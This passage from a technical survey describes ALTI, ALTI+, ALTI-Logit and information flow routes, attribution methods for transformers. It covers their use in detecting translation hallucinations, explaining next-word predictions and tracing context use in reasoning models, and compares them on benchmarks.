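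In the last experiment, Ferrando and colleagues induced hallucinations in the German-English model by inserting a token for an unknown word into the target prefix. They counted a translation as hallucinated if its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, fell from at least 20 without the token to 3 or less with it. Source contribution fell sharply in these cases. However, ALTI+ compares the contributions of the source and the target prefix, and the experiment altered the prefix, so it could not establish that source contribution also falls when a model hallucinates on its own.

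### Detecting natural hallucinations

Natural hallucinations are rare, which makes them hard to study. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) used an existing set of 3,415 translations by one German-English model. Earlier researchers had used ten methods for finding suspicious output to select them from 1.8 million translations. Annotators judged 323 to be hallucinations and 1,044 to contain less severe errors. Some hallucinations were fully detached, meaning nothing in them came from the source, while others were only partly wrong or kept repeating a phrase.

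Dale and colleagues scored each translation by averaging the source contribution over its tokens. They compared this score with several alternatives. Sequence log-probability is the average log-probability that the translation model assigned to its own output. COMET-QE is a separate model trained to estimate translation quality. LaBSE converts sentences in different languages into vectors and measures their similarity, and XNLI estimates whether the source and the translation imply each other. The table shows precision at 90% recall, which is the share of flagged translations that are hallucinations when the threshold is set to catch 90% of all hallucinations.

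| Detector | Fully detached hallucinations | All hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | 31.0% | 13.9% |
| ALTI+ source contribution | 67.4% | 12.5% |
| COMET-QE | 6.0% | 14.2% |
| XNLI | 60.4% | 24.1% |
| LaBSE | 70.3% | 25.9% |

For fully detached hallucinations, ALTI+ was more than twice as precise as log-probability and nearly as precise as LaBSE, without needing a second model. For hallucinations in general, it was little better at this threshold than flagging translations at random, with a precision of 12.5% compared with 9.5%. To catch 90% of the 323 hallucinations, it would have to flag about 2,300 of the 3,415 translations.

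Dale and colleagues suggest that averaging over tokens is the cause. Suppose that correct tokens have a source contribution of 0.6 and invented tokens 0.3. A translation of 20 tokens scores 0.3 if the model invented all of them, but 0.54 if it invented only four, and a correct translation with many word endings could also score 0.54. The scores partly fit this explanation. Partial hallucinations formed two groups, one scoring like full hallucinations and the other like ordinary errors.

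Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, found that the sentence "The staff were very friendly and helpful" appears 104 times in the dataset as the translation of unrelated German text. A detector's score on the dataset may therefore depend heavily on how well it handles this one sentence.

Dale and colleagues also used source contribution to replace bad translations. They generated ten alternatives for each sentence by randomly switching off parts of the model, and kept the one with the highest score. Three annotators judged the results for 200 source sentences, more than half of which originally had hallucinated translations.

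| Method of choosing the translation | Hallucinated | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original translation | 53% | 20% |
| ALTI+ source contribution | 22% | 49% |
| COMET-QE | 22% | 54% |
| LaBSE | 16% | 56% |

LaBSE's advantage over ALTI+ was statistically significant on both measures, while the differences between ALTI+ and COMET-QE were not. The trial did not include alternatives picked at random, so some of the improvement may come from translating the sentence again. In a separate automatic evaluation, choosing translations by source contribution slightly lowered quality when the original translation was already correct. A high source contribution is a sign that the model used the source, but it doesn't show that the translation is good.

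### Results from 18 translation directions

One German-English model is a narrow basis for conclusions about translation in general. In *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) collected translations in 18 directions from a version of NLLB-200, a multilingual model from Meta. Sixteen directions are between English and eight other languages, five with plenty of training data (Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Spanish) and three with little (Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba). The other two are between Spanish and Yoruba. Professional translators marked hallucinated words in the translations and omissions, which are source words that the translation leaves out.

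The detection score in this study is the share of translation pairs that a detector ranks correctly by severity, so 0.5 is chance. Averaged over all directions, sequence log-probability scored 0.79 for hallucinations, LaBSE 0.78 and ALTI+ 0.74. ALTI+ did not keep the advantage it had shown on severe German-English hallucinations in this broader test. Dale and colleagues describe log-probability as the more stable detector. BLASER 2.0-QE, a quality estimator built on multilingual sentence vectors, matched the best methods for languages with plenty of data and beat them for the others.

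Source contribution has an advantage over some external models when data is scarce. On a combined test of hallucinations and omissions, LaBSE's average score fell from 0.83 in high-resource directions to 0.67 in low-resource ones, and XNLI's fell from 0.79 to 0.52, while ALTI+'s rose from 0.62 to 0.67. But BLASER, another external model, scored higher than ALTI+ in both groups, at 0.85 and 0.79.

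The English-Spanish examples in *HalOmi* show why no threshold for the averaged score works well:

| English source | Spanish output | Source contribution | Annotators' label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence about Larry Grayson and Wikipedia | A correct translation | 0.64 | Correct |
| A date and time | A sentence about a social security bill | 0.23 | Hallucination |
| "Jeez" | "Dios mío" | 0.58 | Correct |
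| "Bye" | "Hasta luego, amigo" | 0.58 | Hallucination |
| "Speaker of the House" | Adds "de Representantes" | 0.64 | Hallucination |

The invented sentence about social security stands out clearly. The detectors missed the hallucination in the last row, which has the same source contribution as the correct translation in the first row. Its label is debatable, because "House" does refer to the House of Representatives. The annotators' guidelines based severity on the number of unsupported words, not on how misleading they were.

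Scoring individual words avoids the averaging. Source contributions then identified hallucinated words better than log-probability did, reversing the ranking. Log-probability tended to wrongly flag the beginnings of sentences, where many continuations are plausible, while source contributions tended to wrongly flag the ends of words, which can be predicted from the letters before them. Combining the two worked better than using either alone.

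To detect omissions, Dale and colleagues transposed the source contribution score so that it measures how much the translation used each source token, averaged over the source, rather than how much each translated token drew on the source. The transposed score reached 0.77 at finding omissions in translations without hallucinations, compared with 0.64 for LaBSE and 0.48 for ordinary source contribution. Some of this success may come from length alone. Both scores add up the same table of attributions, but source contribution divides the sum by the number of translated tokens, while the transposed score divides it by the number of source tokens. The transposed score therefore equals source contribution multiplied by the ratio of the translation's length to the source's, and a translation that omits a sentence is usually short. Dale and colleagues did not test the length ratio by itself.

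Dale and colleagues also tested whether artificial hallucinations are a fair substitute for natural ones. They made NLLB hallucinate more often by multiplying the output of every cross-attention block by 0.3, and had the translations annotated in the same way. ALTI+ scored 0.83 on these translations and log-probability 0.72, whereas log-probability had done better on the natural ones. The ranking still differed between the two datasets after they were matched for types of error. Shrinking the cross-attention output weakens the connection that ALTI+ measures, which probably made the artificial hallucinations easier for it to detect. The same concern applies to the 2022 experiment with the disturbed prefix.

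### Translation by large language models

Large language models usually translate with only a decoder. The source sentence is part of the prompt, often after several example translations, so there is no cross-attention and ordinary ALTI can trace the whole context. *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* (Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins, 2024) applies ALTI in this way to Llama-2 and to Tower, a version of Llama-2 trained further on translation. Each model had seven billion parameters and received five examples per prompt.

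In one case, Tower ignored the German sentence and copied the translation from the first example. The source contributed about a quarter as much as that example. To test this more widely, Zaranis and colleagues had a larger model, Llama-3-70B, label fully detached hallucinations, and measured how well low source contribution identified them. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, it scored 97.3 for Tower from German to English and 88.7 for Tower from English to Russian, but only 52.3 for Llama-2 from English to Russian. Tower's hallucinations, unlike Llama-2's, were mostly copies of the examples, so the method seems to detect copying from the prompt more than hallucination in general.

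The study also found that earlier examples contributed more than later ones. This could be a real tendency of the models or an artifact of the method, since rollout in decoders is biased towards the beginning of the text. Zaranis and colleagues placed a task description before the examples and found that it contributed little, which suggests that position alone doesn't explain the result. But they summed contributions over all the tokens in each part of the prompt, so a one-line description may have had a low total because it has few tokens.

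More recent comparisons of detectors mostly test methods that need only the source and the translation. In *Machine Translation Hallucination Detection for Low and High Resource Languages*, Benkirane, Gongas and colleagues (2024) asked language models whether translations from HalOmi contained hallucinations. For high-resource languages, Llama-3-70B beat BLASER by 0.16 on a correlation scale from −1 to 1. For low-resource languages, the best model, Claude Sonnet, led by only 0.03. The comparison did not include ALTI+. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) also found that large language models detect hallucinations well, but that much smaller inference models, of the same kind as XNLI, do well too. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) used BLASER to find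 hallucinations for training.

The errors have changed as well. *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (2025) distinguishes between detachment from the source, such as invented content, and detachment from the instructions, such as leaving the text untranslated. Source contribution is poorly suited to detecting the second kind, because a model that copies the source word for word relies on it heavily. Vasileva and Sim, who work for a commercial translation provider, describe additions of only a word or two that fit the context. In one example, the Dutch translation of a sentence about an unnamed country's nuclear programme added the words "North Korea". LaBSE could not reliably detect such small additions. A word aligner that flagged any two consecutive unmatched words found 77% of them, but only 22% of its warnings were correct. Some of the false alarms were helpful clarifications, such as spelling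 out an abbreviation.

Averaged source contribution would probably struggle with these additions for the same reason it missed partial hallucinations in 2022. Token-level scores might do better, but Vasileva and Sim did not test them. They chose an external aligner because their evaluation system cannot access the translation model's attention weights, and ALTI+ needs even more of the model's internals. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026) also discuss ALTI+ in *Fact over Fiction*, but they train a separate model to detect hallucinated words in translations from Sinhala to English. When they shuffled or removed the Sinhala source, the detector's sentence-level score fell from 0.970 to chance, which confirms that it compares the two texts. However, they trained and tested it on artificial corruptions, so the result may not carry over to hallucinations that translation models produce on their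 own.

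## ALTI-Logit: tracing a language model's prediction to its context

ALTI estimates how much each token contributes to a model's final representation. A language model uses that representation to score every token it could write next, so ALTI gives the same attributions whether we ask why the model preferred "has" to "have" or why it preferred "has" to "banana". *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALTI-Logit to separate such questions by estimating how much each token of the context raised or lowered the logit of a particular next word.

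### The logit as a sum

Residual connections carry each token's representation up through the layers, and every set of attention heads and every feed-forward network adds a vector to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. At the last position t of a text, in a model with L layers, it ends as

x_t^L = x_t^0 + Σ_l a_t^l + Σ_l o_t^l

where x_t^0 is the token's starting vector, a_t^l is what the attention heads of layer l added, and o_t^l is what that layer's feed-forward network added.

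The model then multiplies this vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one column U_w for each token w in the vocabulary. The result for each column is that token's logit. Because the final representation is a sum, the logit is one too:

logit_w = x_t^0 · U_w + Σ_l a_t^l · U_w + Σ_l o_t^l · U_w

Each term is the amount that one component added to or subtracted from the logit. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the blogger nostalgebraist had already applied the unembedding matrix to partial sums, a technique known as the logit lens. The early layers mostly gave nonsense, later ones gave shallow guesses such as words of the right part of speech, and the guesses improved in the layers after that.

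### From layers to tokens

ALTI-Logit splits each attention update a_t^l into transformed vectors, one for each token representation entering the layer. The formula differs slightly from the one for BERT because GPT-2 normalizes before the attention heads. The model divides each token representation by its own standard deviation, and ALTI-Logit treats these standard deviations as constants. The biases of the normalization and of the value vectors are now part of a token's transformed vector, so only the output bias is not assigned to any token.

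The update that position j makes to the logit in layer l is

u_j^l = T_tj^l(x_j^(l−1)) · U_w

A simpler variant, which Ferrando and colleagues call Logit, credits this whole update to the token at position j and adds up the layers. It assumes that each representation still contains only its own token. ALTI-Logit instead uses ALTI's mixing matrix for the layers below, whose entry m_js^(l−1) is the share of input token s in the representation at position j:

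score(s) = Σ_l Σ_j m_js^(l−1) · u_j^l

Suppose a model has processed "Once upon a" and is scoring "time". In one layer, the representation at the second position adds 10 logits and the one at the third adds 4. If "upon" makes up half of the second representation and a quarter of the third, its score from this layer is

10 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 = 6 logits

The Logit variant would assign all 10 logits from the second position to "upon". ALTI-Logit assigns 5 of them to "upon" and the other 5 to "Once", the only other token that position can take information from.

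The scores can be negative, like those of DecompX, but the sign comes only from the last step, where a representation updates the logit. ALTI's shares are never negative, so every token mixed into a representation gets the sign of that representation's update. If a representation that is half "not" and half "good" lowers a logit by 4, each word scores −2, even if "not" alone caused the drop.

Many words in a context raise the logits of "has" and "have" alike, simply because a verb should come next. Contrastive explanations, which Yin and Neubig proposed in 2022, remove this shared part by subtracting a token's score for the rejected word f from its score for the chosen word w:

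score_(w−f)(s) = score_w(s) − score_f(s)

Given the text "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 Small predicted "has" over "have", and the contrastive version of ALTI-Logit identified "report" as the reason. Two gradient methods and erasure, which deletes one token at a time and measures the change in the prediction, did not identify "report", and their results differed.

### Tests against grammar

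To test this more widely, Ferrando and colleagues used sentences in which grammar determines the correct next word, and checked whether each method gave a high rank to the earlier word that determines it. The sentences came from nine subsets of BLiMP, from a separate collection on subject-verb agreement with distracting nouns, and from an indirect object task, in which a text such as "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to" should continue with "Evelyn". They tested three sizes of GPT-2, one OPT model and two BLOOM models, with between 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

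The measure is mean reciprocal rank. A method scores 1 for a sentence if the decisive word comes first in its ranking, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The table shows the paper's results averaged over the subsets of each collection, with GPT-2 Small before the slash and GPT-2 XL after.

| Method | BLiMP | Subject-verb agreement | Indirect object |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.60 / 0.65 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
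| Logit | 0.73 / 0.72 | 0.51 / 0.50 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Erasure | 0.63 / 0.63 | 0.41 / 0.43 | 0.87 / 0.64 |
| Gradient norm | 0.55 / 0.52 | 0.45 / 0.50 | 0.86 / 0.83 |
| Gradient times input | 0.48 / 0.51 | 0.29 / 0.33 | 0.11 / 0.13 |
| Random ranking | 0.51 / 0.51 | 0.28 / 0.29 | 0.25 / 0.24 |

On BLiMP, tracing the mixing made almost no difference on average, but it made large differences in both directions on particular kinds of sentences. Where a determiner decides the form of a noun one or two tokens later, as in "these children", Logit scored 0.76 on GPT-2 XL and ALTI-Logit scored 0.55. ALTI-Logit passes part of the determiner's score back to earlier words, which lowers the determiner's rank. In the subject-verb sentences where the subject was farthest from the verb, about 16 tokens on average, ALTI-Logit scored 0.63 and Logit 0.42. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that tracing the mixing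 helps with long contexts, and they found the same advantage on subject-verb agreement in all six models. Distance can't be the whole explanation, though, because ALTI-Logit also did much better on pronouns such as "herself", whose evidence is only about three tokens back, and both variants were perfect on indirect objects about 15 tokens away.

The paper's claim that its methods align "consistently" better than the baselines holds for the averages but not for every subset. One subset contains sentences like "Even Danielle also leaves", where "even" is the decisive word because it rules out "ever" in place of "also". On this subset, with GPT-2 Small, ALTI-Logit scored 0.42, below the random ranking's 0.60, while the gradient norm scored 0.79.

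The subject-verb results also contain an error. Arras and colleagues found that the 2023 test marked the first subject in each sentence as decisive, even when the verb belonged to a different subject. They built a corrected set of 29,000 samples, on which ALTI-Logit scored 0.81 for GPT-2 Small instead of about 0.60. They attribute the change to the labeling errors, although they also removed trivial samples and counted only correct predictions. The table shows mean reciprocal rank on their data. AttnLRP developed from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which treats the attention weights as constants, as ALTI-Logit does.

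| Model | ALTI-Logit | LRP | AttnLRP | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.31 |

Arras and colleagues could not explain why the order reverses between model families. In their examples from the smaller Llama model, ALTI-Logit gave high scores to both the subject and the token that marks the beginning of the text. This may be one factor, since a high-scoring marker can push the subject down the ranking.

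### Layers and translation

ALTI-Logit calculates a score in every layer, so it also shows which layers shape a prediction. In the GPT-2 models, the layers that changed the logits most were those whose scores agreed best with grammar. For one BLiMP subset, these were layers 28, 35 and 40 of the 48 in GPT-2 XL. In GPT-2 Small, the indirect object had its largest effects in layers 10 and 11, where earlier intervention studies had found heads that copy names. Some of these heads raise the logit of the correct name and others lower it, and the head-level scores showed both effects.

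Ferrando and colleagues applied the same idea to translation models. They measured how much each source token's representation raised the logit of the word in the human translation, and took the largest updates as word alignments. For the German-English model, the alignment error was 26.0%, compared with 38.8% for the contributions that ALTI+ uses. For the multilingual model M2M, it was 27.3%, compared with 36.4%. The comparison uses updates within a single layer and no mixing matrix, so the improvement comes from measuring effects on the logits. Part of the improvement may come from using the word in the human translation, since the earlier methods describe the model's own prediction.

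### What the scores leave out

ALTI-Logit does not trace the feed-forward updates o_t^l back to input tokens. Suppose attention brings information about "report" to the last position, and a feed-forward network then uses it to raise the logit of "has" by 3. ALTI-Logit attributes that increase to the network's update, not to "report". The token scores omit these updates, the biases and the last token's starting vector, so they don't add up to the logit.

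The missing part matters for the grammar that the tests examine. Ferrando and colleagues found individual units in GPT-2 Small's feed-forward networks that favour singular nouns after "this" or "that", plural nouns after "these" or "those", and singular verbs after singular subjects. After "William described this", one such unit raises "movie" relative to "movies", presumably because of the word "this", but the token scores do not include the unit's effect.

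Agreement with grammar, like agreement with human word alignments, does not prove faithfulness, because a model might choose the right verb using some other clue. Ferrando and colleagues excluded two BLiMP subsets for this reason. In "Many people have", the model could use either "many" or "people", so no single word was clearly the evidence. They found that the decisive words contributed less when a model chose the wrong form, which suggests that the scores reflect something the model uses. But the method makes no interventions, and they recommend it as a debugging tool alongside others, not as a definitive explanation.

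*RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) used interventions to test attention rollout, which relies on matrix multiplication as ALTI-Logit does. The study replaced single tokens in 576 prompts for Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models and measured how much the answer's score changed. Rollout mostly ranked tokens by how early they came. On questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, its average correlation with the measured effects was 0.32, compared with 0.68 for a score based only on the strongest single path through the attention weights. Jin and colleagues attribute rollout's ranking to the larger number of paths from earlier tokens. In a model with 28 layers, 28 paths lead to the last position from the token just before it, but about 3 × 10^27 lead there from a token 100 places back.

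They did not test ALTI or ALTI-Logit. ALTI's measured contributions can make most of those paths negligible, and ALTI-Logit applies the multiplication only to the layers below each update, so the bias may be weaker. Evidence on ALTI is mixed. Zaranis and colleagues studied translation prompts with five examples. In models without training on translations, the first example had the highest contribution over 95% of the time. When they replaced the last example with the test sentence and its correct translation, the bias almost disappeared for the other positions, but in these models the first example still had the highest contribution far more often than chance would predict.

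### Information flow routes

A year after ALTI-Logit, Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, reused ALTI's contribution formula without multiplying the contribution matrices across layers. Their method treats the model as a graph and starts from the final representation. It applies the formula to each vector summed to form that representation, discards those that score below a threshold, and repeats this for each remaining source until it reaches the input. The resulting graph shows which attention heads and feed-forward networks mattered for the prediction.

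Information flow routes do include feed-forward networks, each as a single connection. The method also scores each attention head's vector separately, whereas ALTI first adds up all the heads. If two heads pass on exactly opposite vectors from the same token, the vectors cancel and ALTI counts no contribution from them, but information flow routes can still credit the one that points towards the sum. Unlike ALTI-Logit's scores, the method's scores aren't tied to a particular word, because they again describe the final representation.

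Ferrando and Voita compared their routes with circuits that other researchers had found by patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state with its state on a different text. On the indirect object task, the routes included most of the known heads in GPT-2 Small, plus some that were active for almost any text. Subtracting the results for a contrasting text removed these extra heads. Their method processed 50 examples in 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for an automated patching method.

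This speed let them survey Llama 2-7B on ordinary text. The heads that passed on information from the previous token were among the most important in their layers, and other heads mattered mainly for code, arithmetic or languages other than English. They also found that the first full stop in a text often behaved like the beginning-of-text marker, even after an abbreviation such as "St." *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual models, used information flow routes together with patching. According to the study, the routes don't need carefully matched pairs of sentences but tend to include more general-purpose components.

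### Use on reasoning models

Current models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that these reasoning tokens absorb much of the attribution, so less of it reaches the prompt. Explaining a long output one token at a time is also slow. Their method, FlashTrace, handles whole passages of output together and traces the attribution absorbed by the reasoning back to the prompt over several steps. Memory is also a constraint, and Zaranis and colleagues had to leave out long prompts when they ran ALTI on models with seven billion parameters.

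In *DeltaTrace*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested information flow routes on Qwen3-8B with 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks. They masked the highest-ranked prompt tokens in 20 steps and measured how quickly the model's score for its original response fell. Information flow routes beat AttnLRP on all 13 tasks but lost to FlashTrace on 12 and to DeltaTrace on 11. DeltaTrace compares the model's internal states with and without the prompt tokens in question. On mathematics problems, where lower is better, the scores were 0.354 for information flow routes, 0.368 for AttnLRP, 0.349 for FlashTrace and 0.232 for DeltaTrace. When a prompt asked for eight facts hidden in a long text, the top tenth of tokens ranked by information flow routes contained 1% of the relevant text, compared with 14% for DeltaTrace.

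*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) also uses contrastive explanations, to diagnose the failures of large language models on realistic benchmarks, but it calculates the scores with AttnLRP instead of ALTI-Logit's method. In a comparison on 60 failures, perturbing the tokens that AttnLRP ranked highest fixed all 60, while the gradient baseline left some unfixed.
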